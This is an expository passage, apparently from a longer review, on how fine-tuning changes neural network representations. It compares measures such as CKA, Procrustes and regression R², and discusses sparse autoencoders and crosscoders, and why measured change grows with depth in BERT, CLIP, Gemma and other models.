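Their argument for ReLU networks uses the inputs at which each unit switches on. As the input varies, a unit's activation bends from flat to rising where its weighted sum crosses zero, and the next layer's weighted sums bend at the same inputs. Suppose a linear map relates the weighted sums of two networks in one layer, and another does so in the next. A linear map can't create a bend or move one to other inputs, so the next layer's weighted sums must bend at the same inputs in both networks. Each bend comes from a particular unit, so the two networks'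 units must correspond one to one, apart from their order and scale.

The theorem covers only units that the task uses. A unit counts as used if some inputs lie on each side of its threshold and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. If a task needs at least $m$ such units and the layer has $d$, at least $m/d$ of the units must correspond, which could be a small fraction in an oversized network. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, since real networks never match exactly.

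This suggests that fine-tuning should rarely produce the clean rotation in the example among hidden ReLU units. Rotating two units' weighted sums would change which inputs switch them on, and the next layer couldn't undo that by changing its weights. If two successive layers had a regression R² close to 1 but low unit-wise scores, trades or unused units would be a likelier explanation than rotation. The argument doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, which has no nonlinear function of its own, so a whole-layer measure is a more natural choice there.

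### When CKA is misleading

CKA is the most popular of the four measures, and its main weakness follows from how it weights directions. A principal component is a direction in activation space, and the components of a layer are ordered by how much of its variance they carry. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance along the $i$-th component of the old layer and $u_X^i$ the normalised list of the inputs' positions along it, and likewise for the new layer. Then

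$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}} .$$

Without the $\lambda$ terms, and with $p$ as the denominator, this would be the mean squared canonical correlation. The $\lambda$ terms make CKA depend mostly on the directions with the most variance. Because the variances are multiplied together, a direction with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much.

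The next table shows the consequences for a layer of 100 uncorrelated units, assuming enough inputs to make chance agreement negligible. All the units start with equal variance except in the last row, where one unit has 100 times the variance of each of the others.

| What fine-tuning does | Mean unit-wise R² | Regression R² | CCA | Procrustes similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes the units in pairs, as in the example | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
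| Multiplies one unit by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Keeps the strong unit and replaces the other 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

In the last row, CKA is nearly 1 even though 99 of the 100 units now respond to different patterns. Every unit in the middle row responds to the same pattern as before, yet CKA is very low. Transformers could easily produce either result, because a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values. If fine-tuning doesn't change those coordinates, CKA may be close to 1 however much the others change.

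Ding and colleagues found this insensitivity in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the weakest, and compared the result with the intact layer. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models pre-trained with different random seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on what remained of the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

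| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% for the intact layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that gives more weight to directions that matter more in the original layer, looks best here. But it did badly when Ding and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two such models were less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes was a reasonable compromise across both tests. It also did consistently well when Ding and colleagues checked how closely each measure followed differences in accuracy across thousands of comparisons.

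A few unusual inputs can also dominate CKA. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) investigated why long runs of layers in very deep or wide image networks have almost identical CKA scores. In one network, pictures with blue backgrounds produced far larger activations than the rest, and in an otherwise identical network with a different random seed, pictures with white backgrounds did. These pictures determined the strongest component in all the layers with high similarity. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of pictures removed the high similarity in all three networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. They also report that starting from a pre-trained network can weaken the effect.

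Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when a single input moves. Suppose that the new table is an exact copy of the old one, except that the row $\hat x$ moves further and further away. Then CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda^i\right)^2}{\sum_i(\lambda^i)^2}.$$

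$D$ is the effective number of directions the layer uses. With 10,000 inputs, a typical $\hat x$ and $D=100$, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 rows are unchanged. In their test on a real network, the point had to move very far before CKA collapsed. Moving a whole class of pictures lowered CKA much sooner, even though they chose a direction that let the same linear classifier still sort more than 90% of the pictures correctly.

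Davari and colleagues then trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all its layers look alike or all look different, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. In another experiment, they made the grid of similarities between layers form a picture of a Christmas tree. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train a network to change its CKA scores, and the researchers say that the problematic changes may never occur in many applications. But their results show that CKA can change a lot without a large change in behaviour.

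CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. For two unrelated layers, each with $p$ uncorrelated, equally strong units, ordinary CKA on $n$ inputs averages roughly $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.41 for 2,048 units and 3,000 images. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) therefore reports a debiased version, which leaves out the comparison of each input with itself.

Debiasing doesn't remove the error entirely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. One does exist for the squared distance between the two matrices of input similarities, but that distance also depends on the layer's overall scale. Much of their analysis concerns brain recordings, which capture only a sample of the neurons. In a fine-tuned network every unit can be recorded, so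 the only sampling error comes from the limited number of inputs.

That problem is manageable with enough inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed linear CKA for pairs of vision models on 500 random sets of 10,000 images and found the values stable.

The same study found that a variant of CKA that emphasises very close neighbours needed 30,000 images to give a stable score. A stable score can still be misleading, because dominant directions would distort it in the same way every time.

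Even a correct CKA value is hard to interpret. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that CKA falls with the square of a small change, and counts a language model's layer as affected by a system prompt once CKA drops below 0.95. In a layer of uncorrelated, equally strong units, reaching that value would take added noise 23% as large as the activations. Unit-wise R² also falls with the square of the change, so a score of 0.95 on either measure indicates a larger change than it may seem to.

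It seems best to report CKA with Procrustes or a held-out regression R², and to recompute CKA without the inputs that produce the largest activations. Davari et al. and Xiong et al. both recommend using several measures.

### Fine-tuned BERT and CLIP models

In an early whole-layer study of fine-tuning, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) used a different measure from these four. They fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT model on tasks such as labelling parts of speech and the functions of prepositions. In each layer, they grouped the words by their correct label and measured the distance between every pair of groups, which gives 780 distances for 40 labels. They then correlated the distances before fine-tuning with those after it. Rotating the layer changes none of the distances, and rescaling the whole layer doesn't affect their correlation.

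The higher layers changed more than the lower ones, but their correlation with the original stayed above 0.5. Zhou and Srikumar call this surprisingly high and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement of the labels. Their conclusion may be too generous, since a correlation of 0.5 means the old distances explain only a quarter of the variance in the new ones. A comparison with a separately pre-trained BERT would have provided a baseline for the correlation. The measure also leaves out how words are arranged within each group.

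In another experiment, they tested how well the last layer as a whole separated 40 functions of prepositions after fine-tuning on different tasks. Unit-wise R² can't measure this separation.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from their nearest neighbour | Labels closer to it | Accuracy on preposition functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition functions | 40 | 0 | 89.58% |
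| Preposition roles, a similar task | 27 | 13 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | 83.24% |

Labelling parts of speech requires the model to treat all prepositions alike, and fine-tuning on this task moved each of the 40 groups closer to another group. Unit-wise R² could show that the units had changed, but not that the change had made these words harder to tell apart.

More recently, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used CKA alongside a sparse autoencoder to study CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder as a classifier and compared its final representation of each picture with the original encoder's. They also used the autoencoder, which they had trained only on the original model, for two other measures. The fraction of variance unexplained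 (FVU) is one minus the R² of the autoencoder's reconstruction of the representations. Feature overlap is the share of the original features that are still active after fine-tuning.

| Model | CKA with the original | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of the original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
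| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed representations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the autoencoder's reconstruction is worse than no reconstruction at all, but FVU alone wouldn't show why. The autoencoder's features are fixed directions in the original coordinates, so rotating the representation could ruin the reconstruction without losing any information. CKA ignores rotations, so a value of 0.40 means that the relations between pictures changed too. But CKA could also have fallen this far because a few directions became much stronger, as in the layer where one unit grew tenfold. A held-out regression R² would help distinguish that from a loss of information, but Morelli and colleagues don't report one.

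The penalty in the last row is the squared distance between each picture's new and old representation, coordinate by coordinate, so it discourages rotation as well as any other change. CKA rounds to 1.00 and FVU hardly changes, yet a third of the original features are no longer active. Weak features contribute little to the variance, so CKA barely depends on them. The autoencoder also keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each picture, so a feature just above the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change. Adding a little random noise to the original representations and measuring the overlap again would show how much of the loss comes from the cut-off.

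## The view that learned features should be compared

A whole-layer measure can show that a layer changed, but not what changed in it. Unit-wise R² gives more detail, but this is useful only if each unit stands for something in particular. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to legal citations, cake recipes and the colour blue. The usual explanation is superposition, which Longon and colleagues studied, where a layer represents more features than it has units. If so, a comparison should follow the directions that represent features through fine-tuning, since units are only the coordinates in which the network happens to store them.

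### Three features in two coordinates

Suppose a layer has two coordinates but represents three features, and each input activates only one feature. The layer can store the features as three directions 120 degrees apart.

| Input | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

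Suppose fine-tuning removes feature 3, so that input C gives 0 in both coordinates. If the three inputs are equally common, the fitted R² is 0.89 for coordinate 1 and 0.75 for coordinate 2. Both coordinates seem to have changed somewhat, even though fine-tuning removed one feature and left the other two unchanged.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the last three columns of such a table from the two before them. It turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers into a code $z$ with many more numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the code:

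$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary feature, and $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. Training makes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ small. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used autoencoders with up to 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers each.

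In the example, the biases can be zero and both matrices can contain the three directions. Input B then gives pre-activations (the values before the nonlinear function $\sigma$) of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only feature 2 is active. But if features 2 and 3 were both fully active, the layer's activation would be (−1, 0), and the autoencoder would give each of them an activation of only 0.5. The method therefore depends on few features being active at once, and training has to enforce this.

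One way to make the code sparse is to penalize the sum of its entries, which is called an L1 penalty. Another, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\tau_j$ for each feature and keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds that threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active, and that TopK avoids this. The shrinkage causes problems when researchers look for new features.

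### One frozen dictionary for two models

Features are numbered arbitrarily in each autoencoder, so feature 17 in one has no relation to feature 17 in another trained separately. One can avoid this by training a single autoencoder on the base model, freezing it and applying it to both models. Feature 17 then refers to the same direction before and after fine-tuning, so one can compare features by index without assuming that neurons kept their roles.

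The usual score for the autoencoder is FVU, the measure that Morelli and colleagues used on CLIP:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}=1-R^2 .$$

This is the unfitted R², pooled over all coordinates, except that the prediction is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the same model's activations, whereas unit-wise R² measures how well old activations predict new ones. A low FVU after fine-tuning means that the old directions still suffice to describe the new activations, but the features may be active on different inputs. In the example, FVU is 0 before and after the network loses feature 3.

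So one also has to compare the codes. The closest equivalent of unit-wise R² would be an R² for each feature's activations, but most studies use coarser summaries, such as the cosine similarity between a token's old and new codes, or the overlap of the active features (the number active in both models divided by the number active in at least one).

### Base models and their chat versions

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied frozen dictionaries to six pairs of base and chat models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each base model, they trained TopK autoencoders on ordinary pre-training text at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time.

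Switching the base model's input from pre-training text to chat conversations raised FVU by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. Most of the total loss of 7–8% therefore came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones despite having seen only a quarter as many tokens, so the real gap may be somewhat larger. The Qwen dictionaries lost hardly anything, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

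Galichin and colleagues tested whether the fit was this good only because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. They ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the overlap of active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, the two models shared between 18 and 67. The autoencoder's squared error on the chat activations was still only 0.3 to 0.7 of the squared distance between the two models' activations. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly affects when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. In a case study of refusals, they argue that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B relies partly on features that the base model's dictionary already contained.

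The overlap figures describe the tokens on which the models differ most, and the remaining 83–87% of tokens presumably have a higher overlap. Selecting these tokens also makes the error ratio look better. The squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 is 20% of their squared length, so any autoencoder with a smaller error than that scores below 1 on all of these tokens. The 7–9% loss is an average over ordinary chat text, so FVU on the selected tokens alone would better test whether the old dictionary still describes them well.

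### Further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Chopra started from an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and trained separate copies on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for each task except tool calling, which had 50. For every token in held-out examples, Chopra compared the activation vectors before and after training, then did the same for the codes from a frozen autoencoder. These are the average cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26.

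| Fine-tuned on | Raw activations | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes the gap as a sign of large changes that are not visible in the raw activations. Part of the gap may arise simply because the raw cosine is calculated without subtracting the mean. Suppose each activation vector consists of a constant part of length 5 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that depends on the input. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine is still 25/26, or 0.96. The autoencoder subtracts a bias before it computes the code, which can remove much of the constant part. A raw cosine of 0.960 is therefore weak evidence that little has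 changed, and comparing centred activations would show how much of the gap remains.

The tasks rank differently in the two columns, however. Tool calling changed the raw activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did but changed the features much less. The codes therefore respond to something other than the overall size of the change. Each task had its own test examples, though, which may account for some of the difference.

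Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features throughout training instead of comparing only its start and end. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 600 steps with rewards for correct and properly formatted answers to mathematics problems, and saved 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. They then trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, instead of using a dictionary from the base model, and froze it. A feature that appeared only late in training could therefore still get its own direction.

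At layer 27, close to the output, the overlap of active features with the starting model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. They describe this as a turnover of about 28%. But the autoencoder keeps 32 features per token, and if both models have 32 active, an overlap of 0.716 means that they share about 27, so only about five, or 17%, have been replaced. FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, but at these values the dictionary leaves more than half the variance unexplained, so a good deal could have changed without affecting the codes.

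Only about ten features had large changes in average activation. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Those that became less active included features for the people, objects and units in the problems. Du and colleagues also repeated the training with three other reinforcement-learning methods. Across all features, the changes had an average rank correlation of 0.42 between methods, so part of the drift was a consistent effect of the task and part was specific to the run or the method.

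Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, found a similar concentration after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics solutions and measured how much each feature's activation changed. The 100 most changed features accounted for 25% of the total change, while change in the raw coordinates was spread more evenly. In a sparse code, a few common features may carry much of the activity even before fine-tuning, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning targets a few features. The natural comparison for the 25% would be those features' share of the original activity.

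### Does fine-tuning reuse features or create them?

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning mainly uses existing features in new ways or adds features that the base model lacked. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for reuse. They prompted the base model with worked solutions and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the base model must already have been able to make those changes.

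Morelli and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, since their method forces the network to reuse features. While fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, they penalised any feature that was active on a picture but had been inactive on it in the original model. They also penalised changes that the dictionary could not express. The resulting models matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet and on altered versions of it, so reuse was evidently sufficient for this task. Reuse did not happen by default, because ordinary fine-tuning changed CLIP so much that the same dictionary no longer worked.

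*SharedSAE* (2026) adapted an instruction-tuned Llama model to a frozen dictionary learned on base models. It reports that the dictionary then explained 1.006 times as much of the model's variance as the model's own autoencoder did. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from an unrelated laboratory, scored 1.010 on the same test, so we can infer little from Llama's score about what fine-tuning preserved.

The main evidence for new features comes from crosscoders. A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature has a single activation $f_j$ for a given input but a separate direction in each model:

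$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}} .$$

If the base model has no use for feature $j$, training should shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

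A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value above 0.9 marks it as "chat-only".

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many features classified as chat-only are not specific to the chat model. The original crosscoder enforces sparsity with an L1 penalty proportional to $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, which produces two artefacts.

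The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, which gives $\Delta_j=0.85$. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the crosscoder minimises $(1-c)^2+0.6c$ for the chat contribution and $(0.3-c)^2+0.6c$ for the base contribution. The minimising values are 0.7 and 0, so the feature has $\Delta_j=1$ and looks as if fine-tuning created it, although the base model already had it.

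The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept found in both models either with one shared feature or with a chat-only and a base-only feature that are active together. If each vector has length 1, the L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

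To detect both artefacts, they calculated how much of each chat-only feature best fits the base model's activations and divided this by the amount that best fits the chat model's. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. When a feature is wrongly classed as chat-only, complete shrinkage produces a high ratio in the missed part, and latent decoupling produces one in the reconstructed part. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B failed this check.

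Most chat-only features passed when Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize vector length, and a decoupled pair takes up two of the fixed number of places where a shared feature would take one. The features that passed often had a clear meaning. One responded to questions about the model's own experiences, and another to false statements by the user. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which suggests that much of what is new relates to the chat format.

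Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions on ten models fine-tuned for narrow behaviours and looked for a feature tied to each behaviour. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found such a feature for four or five models, depending on how many features could be active. A version that reserves some features for differences between the models found one for all ten. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a related design, with a separate set of features for each model and another for what the models share.

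Even a perfect crosscoder would not settle the dispute, because it could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own crosscoder. Both models share the activation $f_j$, so if a direction was active on news text before fine-tuning and is active on chat messages afterwards, no single $f_j$ fits both. The crosscoder then has to represent the direction with two features, one base-only and one chat-only.

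A frozen base dictionary is biased the other way. In the example with three features, suppose fine-tuning adds a fourth feature in the direction (−1, 0). The old autoencoder gives features 2 and 3 an activation of 0.5 each, the same as when both old features are fully active together. The new feature therefore looks like a new combination of old ones. Reconstruction is worse on inputs that activate the new feature, but if they are rare, the average FVU barely changes. I therefore expect studies with frozen dictionaries to favour reuse and studies with crosscoders to favour creation, even if they examine the same pair of models.

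### Small shifts at a threshold

The cutoff problem that may have lowered the feature overlap in CLIP can be severe. Suppose 100 features each have a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.02. Fine-tuning raises half of the pre-activations by 0.04 and lowers the other half by the same amount. The old and new pre-activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999. But the lowered half falls below the threshold and becomes zero, so the cosine similarity between the codes is only 0.71, and the overlap of active features is 0.5.

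Many features in real codes lie close to the cutoff, though not all are this fragile. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the codes of sentences and their paraphrases in GPT-2, without changing the model. Among the active features closest to the TopK cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. One feature fell from 128th, the last active rank, to 155th and disappeared from the code. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the chance that a rare feature survived paraphrasing, from 0.645 to 0.497.

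Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, made an even smaller change to the input by adding adjectives to a noun. This typically switched off 20–60% of the features active on the noun, so the features of "yellow shovel" are not just those of "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Many of the features that switched off had been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of those had pre-activations near zero on the noun, so they had fallen below the threshold without being strongly suppressed.

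An overlap of 0.5 between a base model and its chat version is hard to interpret without a comparable baseline, which paraphrases can provide. Another option is to compare pre-activations, which change smoothly, and calculate R² for each feature on the inputs where it is active in at least one of the models. A feature that fell just below its threshold would then count as slightly changed.

The choice of autoencoder matters too. Du and colleagues trained five types on the same activations and compared the directions that reinforcement learning had amplified most. Even among the sparse types, the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30, against 0.05 for random directions. In all five types, formatting features became more active and content features less active, so this general finding is more trustworthy than any list of individual features.

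### When the dictionary goes out of date

A frozen dictionary describes a model less well the further the model moves from its starting point. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models for five generations on text written by the previous generation. For comparison, they gave a second line of models the same amount of training on human-written text. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the original autoencoder did progressively worse on the models trained on generated text than on the comparison models. This kind of training is more destructive than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth generation, the model's perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 2.13 times that of the comparison model.

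A high FVU can mean that the dictionary is out of date or that the new activations are harder to describe with any dictionary. Gupte and colleagues separate the two by training the old autoencoder further on the new model's activations. Any error this removes was due to the outdated dictionary. In their experiments, the further training removed most of the additional error, so the new activations were still easy to reconstruct once the dictionary's directions had been adjusted.

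Individual features did not recover as well. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes, using either the whole code or only its one, two or five most useful features. In Pythia, the adapted autoencoder restored accuracy for the whole code but not for the small sets, because the information was still there but spread over more features. In Gemma 2 2B, the results varied between layers.

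Their explanation is that reconstruction constrains the space the features span more than it constrains the features themselves. For a simplified autoencoder without thresholds, they show that rotating the features within that space leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Adapting a dictionary therefore brings back the problem that freezing it had solved. Feature 17 of the adapted dictionary started as feature 17 of the old one, but someone still has to check that it responds to the same things.

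## Why the measured change usually grows with depth

Many studies of fine-tuning measure change at several layers and plot it against depth. In the resulting layer-wise profile, the early layers usually change little and the late layers change most. In the dog network, unit-wise R² fell with depth, and for food, cars and aircraft the transport-plan trace tended to fall too. Chopra found large changes in autoencoder features at layer 22 of 26, so they may not be typical of the whole model. The pattern is well established but has several possible causes, and only some of them would make the late layers the important ones to train.

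### From image networks to language models

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) reported an early version of the finding in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet to detect 20 kinds of object. For each unit, they collected the objects that activated it above a threshold and calculated the entropy of their class labels, which is low if the unit responds mainly to one class. Units were more selective in later layers both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changed their selectivity significantly only in layers 6 and 7, the last two before the classifier.

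This is a coarse test of whether units kept their roles, because Agrawal and colleagues sorted each layer's units by selectivity before comparing the networks. If a unit had switched from responding to sheep to responding to buses but stayed equally selective, the curves would not have changed.

Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, followed individual channels instead. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network to sort 80,000 paintings into 25 styles, and listed the 100 paintings that activated each channel most strongly before and after. The average overlap between the two lists fell steadily with depth, and so did CKA. One channel in the middle of the network kept 46 of its 100 paintings and went from detecting arches to detecting bigger ones. Another went from detecting flower-like shapes to detecting the pediments of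 houses. Two runs with the same settings could turn the same channel into quite different detectors, so the new task does not explain all of the change. The early layers hardly changed, but they mention an earlier study in which fine-tuning on almost monochrome drawings altered the first filters.

The largest study of language models, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), measured Procrustes distance and CKA at seven depths in 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A line fitted to change against depth sloped upwards in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64 and then fell to about 0.94. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance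 in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers in all four models it tested.

### Are late features more specific to the old task?

The usual explanation is that early layers detect features such as edges and colours, which are useful for almost any task, while late layers detect features that matter only for the original task. Much of the evidence comes from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). They split ImageNet's thousand categories into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new later layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers, and more with four to seven.

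Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which the new later layers learned the same half of ImageNet as the copied ones. Because the task was the same, the copied features could not be too specific for it. But accuracy still fell when the split came in the middle of the network, especially after layer 4 or 5. Units in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new layers could not relearn this co-adaptation on their own. Comparing the two experiments, Yosinski and colleagues attribute most of the drop at layers 3 to 5 to broken co-adaptation, and most of the drop at layers 6 and 7 to specificity.

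The evidence for specificity is strongest in the same two layers where Agrawal and colleagues found significant change, in a network of nearly the same design. But transfer accuracy measures how useful frozen features are for a new task, not how much fine-tuning would change them. Fine-tuning might leave a specific feature unchanged even if the new task doesn't use it, and it might change a general feature.

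If specificity matters, the profile should depend on the new task, and it does. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on several tasks. For two paraphrase-recognition tasks, the last layer stayed close to the original even when the method allowed larger updates. For judging sentiment and grammar, the upper layers drifted further as the updates grew. Billa found that, in eight of nine models, the profile tended to be steeper when the new training objective differed more from the original. Billa's result is only limited evidence that specificity matters, because multiplying every layer's drift by the same number also makes the profile steeper.

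### Change inherited from earlier layers

A layer's activations depend on its inputs as well as its weights, so they can change even if fine-tuning leaves the layer's weights unchanged. Suppose the first layer has two units, $a$ and $b$, and fine-tuning changes only $b$. The second layer has frozen weights and two units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$.

| Input | $a$, old and new | $b$, old | $b$, new | $a-b$, old | $a-b$, new | $a+b$, old | $a+b$, new |
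|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Fitted R² | 1 | | 0.93 | | 0 | | 0.98 |

The unit that computes the difference has an R² of 0, although fine-tuning didn't change its weights. The subtraction cancels most of what $a$ and $b$ have in common and leaves the small part that fine-tuning changed. The unit that computes the sum, in contrast, drifts less than $b$ does.

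Small changes can also accumulate over many layers, so the measured change can grow with depth even if every block changes by the same amount. ResNet-101 has 33 blocks. If each block replaced 1.5% of the variance it passed on with something unrelated, R² after the last block would be $0.985^{33}\approx0.61$, close to the 0.6 that Li and colleagues found in the deepest layers of their dog network.

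Billa's results contain a real example, from runs that froze the bottom half of the layers. When BERT-base trained further on its original objective, the outputs of its frozen layers still changed, probably because the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, could still change. The Procrustes distance, which here runs from 0 to about 1.41, was 0.058 a tenth of the way up the model, 0.082 at a quarter and 0.090 at 40%. With all layers training, the distances at the same depths were 0.066, 0.098 and 0.113. Most of the drift in these layers could therefore occur without any change in their own weights, and the drift grew with depth even when they were frozen.

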